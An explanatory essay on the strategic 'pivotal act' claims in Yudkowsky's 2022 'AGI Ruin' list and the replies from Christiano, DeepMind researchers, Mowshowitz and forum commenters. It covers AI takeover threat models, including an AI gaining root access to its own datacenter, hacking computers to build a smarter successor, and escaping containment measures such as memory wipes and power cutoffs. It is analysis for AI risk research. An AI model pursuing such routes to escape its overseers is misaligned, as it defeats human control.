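# The pivotal-act claims in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" and the replies to them

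## The June 2022 list and what a reader needs to know first

*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on artificial intelligence, posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. It gives 43 numbered points to explain why he expects artificial general intelligence to kill everyone on Earth. Most are technical, but a few near the beginning concern strategy, and two claims among those have drawn objections ever since. Yudkowsky's first claim is that somebody must use an aligned AI (roughly, one that won't kill its makers) to perform a "pivotal act", a single very large act that stops everyone else from building a lethal AI. His second is that no AI weak enough to be harmless could perform such an act. If he is right about both, caution alone won't save anyone, and somebody has to build a dangerous AI and succeed in aligning it.

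Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do almost any mental work a person can. Yudkowsky doesn't define it in the essay, and his examples include systems far beyond human ability, which design self-replicating molecular machines (nanotechnology). But he also writes of doing something weak "with an AGI", so a reader can't tell from the term alone how powerful a system is.

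Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and, in 2000, the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is based in Berkeley, California. MIRI's early research was on how to design a "friendly" AI. By 2024 its leaders had concluded that further AI development would end in human extinction by default, and they turned to governance and public communication. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

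His best-known critic on these points is Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped lead the development of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgments of its answers). He later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and in 2026 he joined OpenAI's board. He is also worried about AI. In *Paul Christiano*, a November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

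### What is in the list

Yudkowsky says he tried several times to write a well-organized version and failed, so he published "a poorly organized list of individual rants" instead. The list is still divided into three sections. Section A, points 1 to 9, describes the strategic situation: how far AI could surpass people, why a single failure could be final, and why nobody can simply opt out. Section B, points 10 to 36, makes up most of the essay and covers the technical difficulties of aligning a powerful system and of finding out what goes on inside it. Section C, points 37 to 43, is about the people working on the problem, who Yudkowsky thinks are making no real progress and have no plan.

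Yudkowsky takes two older ideas for granted and tells readers who don't know them to start elsewhere. One is orthogonality, the thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a very intelligent system won't necessarily come to care about people. The other is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with quite different goals tend to seek the same kinds of power, because an agent will usually get more of what it wants if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. These ideas remove two common reasons for assuming that a given training method won't produce a hostile system, but they don't show that it will.

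The list came out in June 2022, nearly six months before ChatGPT, and the real language model Yudkowsky mentions is GPT-3. His usual example of a careless developer, one that destroys the world six months after a more careful developer holds back, is Facebook AI Research.

### How little would count as success

Yudkowsky makes three preliminary remarks before point 1, numbered −3, −2 and −1. In remark −2 he explains what he means by solving alignment. He would settle for a powerful AGI that "carries out some pivotal superhuman engineering task" with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He is not asking for a proof that the system is safe, an AI that shares human values exactly, good answers to moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, or certainty that the AI won't kill everyone.

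Taken literally, this standard allows a machine with a 45 percent chance of killing two billion people, a risk that no engineer in any other field would approve. Yudkowsky argues that current methods fail to meet even this standard, which he also puts more bluntly: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a shorter restatement that another LessWrong user wrote for newcomers, similarly defines an AI as aligned if it doesn't cause an existential catastrophe.

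Yudkowsky's claim is about whether anyone survives. He already concedes that AI needn't be perfect and that people aren't perfectly aligned with one another, so neither point answers him. His claim is much stronger than "alignment is hard", which also makes it easier to challenge. A critic doesn't have to show that things will go well, only give a good argument for a decent chance of survival by any route.

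Yudkowsky adds that a developer whose AGI was "less than roughly certain to kill everybody" could probably bring the risk below 5 percent with only slightly more effort. He gives no argument for this in the preamble, and the claim isn't obvious. It would follow if alignment methods tended either to fail completely or to work nearly all the time.

The bar is low only for safety. The system must still perform the pivotal task, so an AI that harms nobody because it can't do much also fails the test, just like one that kills everybody. The essay's argument therefore depends heavily on the two strategic claims. If a harmless system or many modest contributions could end the danger, nobody would need to align a dangerously powerful AI before the danger had passed, and much of Section B would lose its urgency.

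Yudkowsky says in remark −1 that none of this is impossible in principle. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple methods that turn out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also thinks they would work out the methods themselves if they had a century and unlimited retries. But they face a deadline, and they have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system capable enough that misalignment would be fatal and nobody could correct it. Point 3 gives examples of such systems: one that can design nanotechnology and has permission to build it; one that can design it, get onto the internet without permission and pay an unsuspecting person to mix the ingredients; and one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Yudkowsky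 grants that developers can learn many things from weaker systems beforehand, but they can't learn from a failure on the first critical try because it would kill them.

### Where the pivotal-act claims sit

The strategic argument runs through points 4 to 7 and point 9, and Yudkowsky returns to it twice in Section B.

| Point | Claim in brief |
|---|---|
| 4 | People can't just decide not to build AGI; restraint by the big developers only buys time. |
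| 5 | Building only a weak, safe system doesn't help, because somebody else will build a stronger one. |
| 6 | Somebody must therefore use an aligned AGI for a pivotal act. |
| 7 | There are no "pivotal weak acts". |
| 9 | An AGI doing something pivotal will be able to kill everyone, and only its design will prevent it. |
| 11 | No pivotal act is so easy that an AI could learn it from millions of cheap, safe practice runs. |
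| 30 | No AI output is both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to save the world once they have. |

Point 8, which the table leaves out, is the general claim that a system that learns to be good at solving the problems people want solved will also become good at solving problems they would rather it didn't.

Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" here to mean a large task done with an aligned AGI that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. He had used the phrase before, for instance in a September 2021 discussion with Ngo that MIRI later published (Ngo and Yudkowsky 2021). His usual example is burning all GPUs, the processors developers use to train and run AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and offers it as a slight overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires. Some critics read "pivotal act" more narrowly, as a sudden move by a small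 group, and part of the later argument is about that reading.

He picked an example he could disown because, he says, every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals considered acceptable in public debate. The editing of the newcomers' summary gives this a little support. A commenter helping with the summary advised its author to drop the whole passage on pivotal acts, calling it wildly inappropriate for technology executives or generals. The author kept the passage but removed the example of burning GPUs.

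A system is "passively safe" if it lacks the ability to do harm, whatever its goals. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge. He contrasts it with a nuclear core, which is safe only while its operators maintain the properties that keep it from melting down, and says any AGI capable of a pivotal act would be like the core.

A pivotal weak act would have to meet three conditions: an AI weak enough to be passively safe could do it, it would prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and people couldn't already do it today without AI. Because of the last condition, which is easy to overlook, a treaty that governments could sign tomorrow wouldn't be a counterexample to point 7, even if it worked.

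### The replies, in order

Well over a hundred later posts link to the list. Four of them matter most here.

- On 19 June 2022 Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, the latter "mostly stated without argument".
- On 12 August 2022 came *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), in which eight safety researchers at Google's AI laboratory rated the points one by one, speaking for themselves and not for the company.
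- On 27 December 2023 Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, assessed Christiano's reply from a position closer to Yudkowsky's, though she disagrees with both men in places.
- On 19 April 2026 a pseudonymous LessWrong user, lc (2026), in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, went back through the list and judged that four years of AI progress had been kinder to Christiano's predictions than to Yudkowsky's.

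The last of these has the chronology slightly wrong. Christiano answered two weeks after the list appeared, not one. lc was not aware of any direct response or reappraisal since 2022, but LessWrong users had posted at least two lists of disagreements with the essay, in January 2023 and September 2024. lc acknowledges not being an alignment researcher and still agrees with most of the list.

The critics use three other terms. The DeepMind researchers write of the "acute risk period", the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably stops it. A pivotal act is supposed to end this period, but the term doesn't imply that a single act has to. Christiano writes of a "decisive strategic advantage", which is enough power over all rivals to impose one's will on the world. He also borrows "free energy" from physics to mean unused opportunities that an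 unaligned AI could seize to grow, such as idle money, spare computers and unpatched security holes.

"Takeoff" means the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In Kosoy's description of the two camps, Christiano expects a slow takeoff, in which each advance adds a little and many companies put it to wide economic use before the next one builds on it. Yudkowsky expects a fast one, with sudden jumps, important advances that barely show up in the economy beforehand, and a winner who takes everything.

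Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would bring faster growth than the world has ever seen, and a fast one could happen without any one project leaping ahead of the others. According to one commenter under lc's post, Christiano has said that he now gives only a 40 percent chance to a slow takeoff in this sense. For the pivotal-act argument, the length of the lead matters more than the growth rate, since Yudkowsky's single act needs a period in which only one developer, or very few, have AGI.

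## The argument that a pivotal act is required

Points 4, 5 and 6 of the list make up one argument. Yudkowsky doesn't set it out in steps, and he leaves one step for point 7 and another unstated. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Once the leading developer can build an AI that could destroy the world, more and weaker actors gain the same ability. Yudkowsky expects five others within two years.
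2. If all the large developers hold back, this still happens, only later.
3. One of the actors able to build such a system will eventually build it, unaligned.
4. A harmless AI does nothing to stop them.
5. People can't stop them without AI.
6. Nobody can wait until the lethal system exists and then defend against it.
7. So whoever has AGI first must use it to stop everyone else, while the number of actors who have it is "few or one".

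Yudkowsky claims in point 7 that people can't manage without AI. He doesn't state the step about waiting, although he comes close in point 2, where he describes a superintelligence killing everybody within the same second.

### Why holding back only buys time

Yudkowsky expects the ability to build a lethal system to spread because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. Both make a system of a given capability cheaper to build, so each year poorer actors can afford one. Suppose a lethal system costs $16 billion today and the cost halves every year. An actor with $1 billion to spend could afford it in four years, so an agreement among all richer developers to hold back would delay it by only that long. Yudkowsky allows one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software.

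The delay is less fixed than this arithmetic implies. Large developers do much of the research that brings the cost down, so if they stopped, the cost would probably fall more slowly and the delay would be longer. A long delay would also be worth having because it would ease the time limit, though developers would still need to succeed on the first critical try. Yudkowsky counts these as separate difficulties and thinks each would be a terrible challenge on its own. He is right that restraint by the big developers doesn't end the danger, but that doesn't mean it achieves little.

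The number of actors matters because the world has to survive all of them. Suppose each actor able to build a lethal system has a 10 percent chance of building one in any given year, independently of the others. The yearly risk is 10 percent with one such actor and about 47 percent (1 − 0.9⁶) with six, the leader and five followers. Over three years, the risk with six reaches about 85 percent. The 10 percent is invented, but the assumption of independence matters more. If alignment turns out to be easy, all six are probably safe, and a frightening accident at one company might make the other five stop. Yudkowsky expects neither, and he points out that some large developers have leaders who openly disdain talk of AGI safety.

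Yudkowsky next argues that a safe AI isn't enough if it doesn't stop other developers from building a dangerous one. People often ask him why developers don't use AI only for some task that seems safe. Sometimes he answers that the task takes more powerful thinking than they realize, and so isn't safe. More often he answers that doing the task won't prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. His example is a sponge, which harms nobody but doesn't stop other developers. This is hard to dispute, because one developer's caution doesn't make another developer's system safe. But a sponge does nothing at all, so the example doesn't show that a weak AI could do nothing useful about rivals. Yudkowsky needs point 7 to show that.

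Yudkowsky says little about why people can't stop other AGI developers without an AGI's help. He writes that the others don't want to be stopped and are "on roughly the same level as you". That may well be true of one company facing another, but it is a weaker reason when most of the world faces a few holdouts. For example, only about nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because other states worked to keep it that way. Christiano and others think governments might do something similar for AI. If they could, they could bring about the halt that Yudkowsky allows as an exception in point 4 without using an AGI.

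### Two years or three months

In this example, month 0 is when the leader can first build a lethal system. On Yudkowsky's figure, five others can build one by month 24. If they gained this ability at even intervals, the first would have it around month 5, which fits his repeated example of Facebook AI Research destroying the world "six months later". For simplicity, the example assumes that all five gain it in month 24. It also assumes that the leader needs 12 months to align its system well enough to use, and three more to carry out the pivotal act.

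A lag measured since 2022 is available for comparison. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best publicly available closed models with the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For each open-weight model, he found the first day that a public closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The right-hand column uses a lag of three months.

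| Event | Lag of 24 months | Lag of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Leader can build a lethal system | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Others can build one | Month 24 | Month 3 |
| Leader has aligned its system | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Leader has completed the pivotal act | Month 15 | Month 15 |
| Result | 9 months to spare | 12 months too late |

The leader succeeds in time only if the lag is at least as long as the time to align the system plus the time to use it. With a lag of 24 months and an act that takes three, alignment can take up to 21 months. With a lag of three months, no time is left for alignment. The leader would have to finish the alignment work on weaker systems before month 0, and much of Section B argues that success on weaker systems won't carry over.

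A shorter lag makes it more urgent to stop the spread of AGI, since a leader who holds back alone gains only three months instead of two years. But it also makes Yudkowsky's remedy harder to carry out, because the period when few actors have AGI has to last long enough for one of them to do something enormous. If the lag is very short, anyone who takes the danger seriously has more reason to stop the spread before month 0, when by definition no one has an AGI powerful enough to do it.

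The three-month figure, 93 days, includes the 29 days that had passed since Moonshot published the model. The better figure for the timeline is the 64-day lag on 4 November, the day the weights came out. That is at the short end of the range. Raschka gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing how long a task each kind of model can handle.

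Other measurements put open-weight models further behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at skills relevant to computer security. These matter more here than general scores because breaking into computers is one of the routes to catastrophe that Yudkowsky lists. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The lag may be shorter on public benchmarks because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests they have seen.

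This is still well short of two years, and shorter than the extra year that Yudkowsky gave an "eager open-source collaborative" in point 7. But Raschka counts only from the public release, and he notes that companies may reach a score privately long before they release anything. If the leader in the table kept its lethal system in-house for six months before releasing it, and followers matched it three months after the release, they would do so in month 9, and the leader would be six months late instead of twelve.

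Yudkowsky describes a handful of developers catching up with the leader one after another. But if one of them publishes its model's weights, everybody with enough hardware has the model that day, and nobody can recall the copies. A leader who wants to stop the others then has to deal with every large cluster of processors in the world instead of a few companies.

None of these measurements concern lethal systems. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model that had been on sale since September, and neither model was lethal. The measurements show how quickly followers copy abilities that leaders have already demonstrated and sold. If the leaders stopped, or kept their best work secret, followers would have to develop new abilities themselves, and nobody has measured how long that takes. Most followers might also be unable to get the hardware needed for a lethal system for years. Still, the figures undermine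 any assumption that the first developer to reach a dangerous level will have a couple of years before others reach it.

### "Burn all GPUs" as a measure of power

Yudkowsky uses burning all GPUs to illustrate roughly how powerful an AI would have to be to prevent somebody else from destroying the world within "six months or three years", and does not propose doing it. He calls the example a mild overestimate, and adds that otherwise burning GPUs would be the smallest act that works and he would have to recommend it. MIRI later published a revised version of the list that replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" in point 6 but keeps the example and the disclaimer.

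Yudkowsky uses the example mainly to test proposals for aligning AI. He asks how a proposal would help align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He thinks many clever-sounding proposals fail this test, either because the system they produce can't do anything that powerful, or because it can but the proposal no longer makes it easy to align.

Developers could have people rate a model's answers, train the model to give answers that people rate highly, and release it as an assistant that writes text and code. The assistant may be safe and useful, but presumably no one could use it to shut down every GPU on Earth, so other developers would remain free to continue developing AI.

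Its defender might reply that the same training will work on a much stronger model. Suppose the stronger model can design tiny machines that find and disable GPUs wherever they are. The raters then have to judge designs they don't understand. A design that looks excellent to them may also do something else, and they can't run it a thousand times to find out. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people will notice, even leaving aside what a misaligned attempt might do. The proposal now fails in the other way, because it gives no reason to expect the training to work on the stronger model, although it might.

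Asking whether a method could align a system powerful enough to burn all GPUs is useful because it forces the method's proponents to say what the aligned system is for, which many alignment papers never do. But the test is only as good as its estimate of the power needed. Some acts might need less power than burning all GPUs and still be enough, and the test would wrongly reject a method that could align a system only for one of those. Yudkowsky says the overestimate is mild but gives no argument for how mild.

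He also concedes that GPU-burning would be "needlessly difficult to align", since the machines would have to operate all over a complicated world. The example therefore overstates both how much power the job takes and how hard it is to align. One LessWrong commenter would instead use AGI to make fast-running digital copies of the best human thinkers, who could then monitor AI projects everywhere and intervene locally where needed. That would also take a very powerful system, but one with different abilities and perhaps fewer ways to go wrong. Such acts can't be neatly ranked by power alone, and a method could be adequate for one and hopeless for another.

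The test also assumes that one system has to do the whole job. An assistant that can't burn GPUs might still contribute to safety, and Christiano's alternative to a pivotal act relies on many such contributions.

### Why nobody could wait and defend

Yudkowsky's remedy is to stop a lethal AI from being built, so he needs a reason why defence against one would fail. If everybody else could defeat it with their own AIs, nobody would have to prevent it from being built.

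A LessWrong post about this part of the list gives the reason as three questions about conflict between powerful AIs: whether attacking is easier than defending, whether a small advantage in intelligence outweighs a large advantage in resources, and whether an attacker can prepare with few resources, or at least quietly. The post illustrates the second question with two AIs that each command a fleet of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150. People and their weaker AIs start with nearly all the world's resources, so they are in a decent position if the less intelligent AI needs only a few more drones to make up the difference, but not if it needs a thousand times as many.

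Nuclear weapons show why it matters how hard a weapon is to make. There is little defence against them apart from the threat of retaliation, yet few states have them, because building them takes scarce uranium and a long, conspicuous effort. If anybody could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, no treaty would help. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example is closer to this hypothetical case, since the AI needs little more than an email account and someone to mix the ingredients.

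According to the post, waiting is hopeless if two conditions both hold. The first is that attack beats defence or a small edge in intelligence is decisive. The second is that the attack takes few resources or is easy to hide. If they don't both hold, many roughly aligned AIs could protect everyone from even the strongest system, provided it wasn't too far ahead of the next best and the defenders didn't conspire with it.

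The post argues that the conditions probably hold, because defenders have to be safe everywhere, while an attacker can choose where to attack and needs only one place where attack is easy. Even if defence had the advantage when the first AIs capable of advanced science appeared, the next generation might invent something within months that reversed it.

One reader of the post objected that history has few weapons of this kind. Russia could choose any line of attack against Ukraine and still failed to overrun it. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost. The author had no firm answer but suggested that the historical record may be misleading. Most aggressors want to conquer their enemies and take what they have, not wipe them out, and Russia has weapons that could destroy Ukraine if that were its aim. Very one-sided conflicts may also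 be poorly remembered because they end too quickly or never start.

The submarines show a gap in the argument from choice of battlefield. The attacker needs a single weapon that favours attack, is cheap and can win the whole war, but these properties might only be found in separate weapons. Suppose each possible line of attack has a 10 percent chance of each property, independently. Each then has a one in a thousand chance of having all three. The chance that at least one qualifies is about 10 percent among 100 lines of attack, and close to certain among 10,000. These numbers are made up, but they show why people disagree about the premise. It will seem almost obvious to those who think a superintelligence could find thousands of options that nobody has thought of, but not to those who think it would work through roughly the options known today.

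Even if the premise is right, it doesn't establish when somebody must act. One commenter suggested that a friendly AGI with the upper hand might be able to wait until a rival system had shown itself to be hostile, as long as it stepped in before the rival had gathered many resources. That would be much less drastic than preventing every rival from existing, though it requires the friendly side to recognize hostility early. Even if defence wins, the danger may not be over. The post describes an AI that can't win a quick war and so spends months or years making money and better products, until it has the advantage in resources too. Defenders would have longer to notice such an AI, but they would still have to act.

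### One act, by an AI, by whoever builds it first

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the list wrote that most people in the community already found it obvious that if many groups deploy AGI, at least one will destroy the world. The commenter said they had avoided the "obvious next thought", which was that one of the first groups to have AGI must "find some fast way to prevent the proliferation of AGI". The commenter blamed this on some people treating alignment as an enjoyable puzzle and others keeping to ideas that sounded respectable.

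One commenter disputed the diagnosis, replying that many researchers had thought about pivotal acts and expected no project to get far enough ahead to carry one out. Another reader admitted they had kept quiet, partly because they feared giving the wrong people ideas and partly because they assumed cleverer people were working on it in private.

The commenter also makes the next step sound more obvious than it is. If the ability to build lethal AI spreads, somebody will eventually misuse it, and defence comes too late, then something has to stop the spread in time. But it doesn't follow that this has to be a single act, that an AI has to perform it, or that the first builder has to be in charge.

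*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, another reply on LessWrong, distinguishes an act by one actor from an outcome that many actors could bring about. The outcome needed here is a world in which nobody can build a lethal AI, or everyone who can is kept in check. Laws, inspections, better computer security and control over chips might together produce it without any one of them being decisive. The advantage of a single act is speed. If work starts when the first AGI is built and rivals have their own three months later, few processes involving many governments will finish in time. But such a process, unlike an act that requires AGI, can start years before AGI exists.

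Yudkowsky thinks people can't prevent a catastrophic AGI from being built without help from AI. That claim is as much about politics as technology, and the spread of GPUs doesn't establish it. Even if people do need help from AI, they might not need a system that could kill everyone, unless Yudkowsky is also right in point 7 that no AI weak enough to be safe could do enough.

The case for leaving the job to the first builder is the weakest of the three. The first builder's only advantage is that, for a while, nobody else has a system that can do the job. That doesn't make the company competent or trustworthy, and it doesn't stop the company from handing the decision to a government. The post on AGI conflict accepts nearly all of Yudkowsky's premises and concludes that the world needs "something like a pivotal act", but it allows that one group might act alone or might have the backing of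 a state or a coalition of states. One LessWrong commenter thought that if the world did agree on such an act, it would just be regulation, and worried about what happens if the world doesn't agree. If every developer expects the first one to shut down the rest, and none of them trusts the others to stop there, each has a strong reason to be first. The race would then speed up, and the winner would have even less time for alignment than the table allows.

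## The argument that no weak system can perform one

Whoever ends up in charge of it, a pivotal act would be much less frightening if a harmless AI could carry it out. Yudkowsky says in point 7 that no such act exists. Three levels of ability, all on one scale, make the claim exact:

- H is the most that people can do now without AI.
- P is the ability a given act needs if it is to stop everyone else from building a lethal AI.
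- D is the level at which an unaligned system becomes dangerous.

A pivotal weak act exists only if some pivotal act requires more capability than people have today but less than an AI would need to do catastrophic harm. If people already had the capability, they could do the act now without an AI. If the act required enough capability to do catastrophic harm, only alignment would prevent an AI able to do the act from causing that harm. Yudkowsky claims that every act that would work requires that much capability.

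He sets D fairly low. In point 9 he counts a system as dangerous if it can kill everybody "or make itself even more dangerous", so a system is already past D if it can break into enough computers to build a smarter successor.

P depends on what the act has to achieve, and Yudkowsky isn't consistent about that. At the start of point 7, the act must prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. A few sentences on, it must prevent any other AGI from coming into existence, which is harder. Close supervision of every large AGI project might stop other AGIs from destroying the world for a year without stopping anyone from building them.

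P also has to cover what happens after the act. A LessWrong commenter asked Yudkowsky whether the nearest government wouldn't arrest a team that had melted the world's GPUs, and then take its AGI. Yudkowsky answered that machines able to find and melt every GPU farm could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. He added that the difficulty of any pivotal act includes keeping its result from collapsing immediately afterwards. An act that looks easy may therefore have a high P because somebody has to defend its result.

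On Yudkowsky's view, the scale runs from no ability on the left to enormous ability on the right, in this order:

> sponge → GPT-4 on Twitter → H → D → P → GPU burner

The sponge can do nothing, so it is safe and useless. "GPT-4 on Twitter" is Yudkowsky's example of a respectable proposal, in which a language model improves public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments about everything. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-4 when he wrote this. The proposal belongs near H because enough people could write the same arguments themselves. He thinks it would be "cool" but wouldn't stop Facebook AI Research. The GPU burner is at the far right because it needs nanotechnology. Since he calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed, the easiest act that works must have a P slightly to its left, though he thinks still to the right of D.

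The three examples show that some systems are too weak to help and that one helpful system would be very dangerous. The dispute is only about systems between H and D, and none of the examples falls in that range, so any claim about those systems has to be supported by argument.

### What the rivals' resistance proves

Yudkowsky assumes that the leading developer's rivals are about as capable as the leader and will resist being stopped. He argues that if the leader knew how to stop them, it could do so now. Since it doesn't know how, it needs a system that can do "things you could not figure out how to do yourself".

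Some people doubt even the first half of this. In a LessWrong thread for beginners' questions, opened the same month as the list, one reader wondered why nobody could just talk to the heads of the main AI companies. The reader thought there should be hundreds of pleas, compromises and bargains to try before anyone concludes that the answer is nanobots. In the terms used here, the reader suspected that P is below H.

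Another user gave five reasons why talking probably won't be enough: the benefits of AI are large, many actors compete for them, cheating is hard to detect, nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, and time may be short. A third user added that someone might eventually build an AGI at home on a single gaming graphics card. The reader's proposal would then mean stopping an entire field of research, which is much more than asking DeepMind to slow down.

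The user with the five reasons also said that countries took 13 years after the discovery of the ozone hole to agree on banning CFCs, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer. The 13 years actually run from 1974, when chemists first warned about CFCs, to 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. British scientists reported the hole itself only in 1985, so governments moved quickly once it was known. They might do the same for AI if an equally clear warning came before the first lethal system, but nobody can promise that one would.

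Suppose Yudkowsky is right that people can't perform a pivotal act alone. Then P is above H, but not necessarily above D. During the Second World War, British codebreakers faced an opponent of roughly equal ability that was determined to keep its messages secret. They couldn't test the settings of the German Enigma cipher machine quickly enough by hand, so they built electromechanical machines called bombes to do it. The bombes did something people couldn't, and there was no risk that they would turn on their operators.

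Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the codebreakers had worked out the method themselves and the bombes only added speed, whereas he has in mind a developer that has no method and needs the AI to come up with one. So his argument works only if people are held back by a lack of ideas. If rivals are hard to stop because, say, there are too few inspectors to go through every data centre's records, a system that supplied more labour could get past H without outthinking anybody.

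If people do lack ideas, Yudkowsky still needs a reason to think that a system able to supply them is dangerous. He gives one in point 10, where he says that anything substantially smarter than people is a threat, even if it can only produce output that people look at. He gives another in point 8, where he says that skills carry over, so nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. This comparison is of limited help, because driving a red car and driving a blue one are the same skill. Finding hidden computer clusters and killing everyone on Earth have some skills in common, such as planning and perhaps hacking, but his critics dispute how much the two tasks overlap.

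### An answer from the beginners' thread

Another reader in that thread quoted point 7 and asked whether anyone could be so confident, since it is hard to prove a negative. One user agreed that it is hard but offered an argument that doesn't require checking every possible act. A pivotal act has to disrupt the plans of other AI companies, and the company that performs it is also an AI company with a plan. An AI that can disrupt the others' plans should therefore be able to disrupt its own maker's plans too, even to the point of getting "root access to the datacenter", or full control of the computers it runs on.

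This is a better route from H to D than anything in point 7, because it explains why power over rivals would also be power over the people controlling the AI. The user conceded that it "does not directly lead to the end of the world". An AI that controls its own data centre hasn't killed anyone, but by the standard in point 9 it may well be able to make itself more dangerous, which is enough.

The argument assumes that the AI would face its makers on the same terms as it would face their rivals, but its makers usually have more control over it. Even before it has done anything wrong, they can read its records, run it in a closed network, wipe its memory between tasks and cut the power. An AI that could beat a rival company with its makers' help might be unable to beat its makers while they watched it. How much this matters depends on how capable the AI is. Few people think that an off switch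 would hold back a system able to design nanotechnology, but the question is whether a weaker system could perform a pivotal act.

Another commenter in the thread went further, saying that any AI weak enough to be safe without alignment is too weak to do anything that a committed group of people couldn't do without it. If so, D is no higher than H, and point 7 is true by definition. But AlphaFold 2 shows that this can't be right as a general rule. The DeepMind system has predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories had worked out in decades of experiments, and it poses no risk of overpowering people. So there is a gap between H and D for at least some kinds of ability. It remains open whether any act that would end the danger falls into that gap.

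The same user suggested that people who knew a reliable way to stop future AGIs would in a sense have solved alignment already. This is wrong, because a ban that everybody obeyed would stop a lethal AGI without anyone learning how to build a safe one.

### Nobody has named one

Yudkowsky also argues from the lack of examples. He says that nobody in his community has successfully named a pivotal weak act because none exists, and he adds, "There's no reason why it should exist." In point 11 he says that people have looked for one.

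A failed search for a weak act is evidence that none exists, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a weak act exists and that none does, and thinks that if one did exist, there is a 90 percent chance that somebody would by now have found it, published it and convinced others that it works. If nobody has, the chance that one exists falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent (0.1 ÷ 1.1). If the chance of a convincing publication was only 20 percent, the chance that one exists falls only to about 44 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.8).

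Zvi Mowshowitz published *On AGI Ruin* (2022), a point-by-point response, eight days after the list appeared. He writes a newsletter, much of it now about AI. His answer to most of Section A is "Yes, obviously", and he mostly agrees that weak systems won't be able to perform a pivotal act, though he hopes there is a way that nobody has found yet. He isn't convinced that every pivotal act is about as hard as burning all GPUs, and thinks some might be much easier.

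His main objection is that the lack of a published idea is weak evidence that none exists. If he had a workable idea, he wouldn't write about it, and it certainly wouldn't be inside the Overton window. He adds that a long search can fail because all the searchers have the same blind spots. A search by a hundred people who have read the same essays and have the same friends may amount to only a few independent attempts.

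Yudkowsky's own behaviour supports Mowshowitz here. He has said elsewhere that he has in mind a real pivotal act that would be easier to align than a GPU burner, but he doesn't name it. This shows that a well-known writer on the subject can keep an idea of this kind to himself for years, though the act presumably needs a dangerous AI and so isn't a counterexample to point 7. Mowshowitz also withholds his reasons for a pessimistic claim. He is very confident that a much smarter AI could get people to do what it wants if they only read its text, and he thinks it would be unwise to explain why.

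The public search may also have been less thorough than point 11 implies. A reader of Mowshowitz's response was puzzled by how little LessWrong discussed possible pivotal acts, given how much depends on them. The reader proposed a document analysing the 20 most common suggestions, or a private essay contest in which trusted judges would publish the harmless entries, return the dangerous ones and pass the promising ones to people with resources.

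Secrecy can't explain all of the silence. People have good reason to keep quiet about sabotage, or anything else that would horrify the public, but anyone who found an act that was legal and popular would want to tell everybody. So the silence is little evidence against a weak pivotal act that would outrage people, and rather stronger evidence against a respectable one.

Even then, someone has to judge what counts as "successfully named". People have proposed candidates, and Yudkowsky rejects them as either too weak to work or too strong to be safe. He may be right each time, but his argument then rests on a series of judgments about particular proposals, each of which someone could dispute. The lack of a successfully named act adds no evidence beyond those judgments.

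Yudkowsky also remarks that there is no reason for such an act to exist. Nobody arranged the world so that the easiest way to stop AGI would require more than people can do but less than what makes a machine dangerous. That is a fair reason not to expect such an act, but it doesn't justify being nearly certain that there is none, because nobody arranged for the easiest way to require a dangerous machine either. The wider the gap between what people can do and what makes a machine dangerous, the less luck it would take for an act to fall inside it. Yudkowsky evidently thinks the gap is narrow, but point 7 contains no estimate of its width.

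Mowshowitz doesn't find his doubts very comforting. A pivotal act that a weak system could perform might exist, but nobody has found one, so nobody can carry it out. Even if his doubts are justified, he says, they mostly don't change what people need to do or give anyone a way to do it.

### Why point 9 compares an AGI to a reactor core

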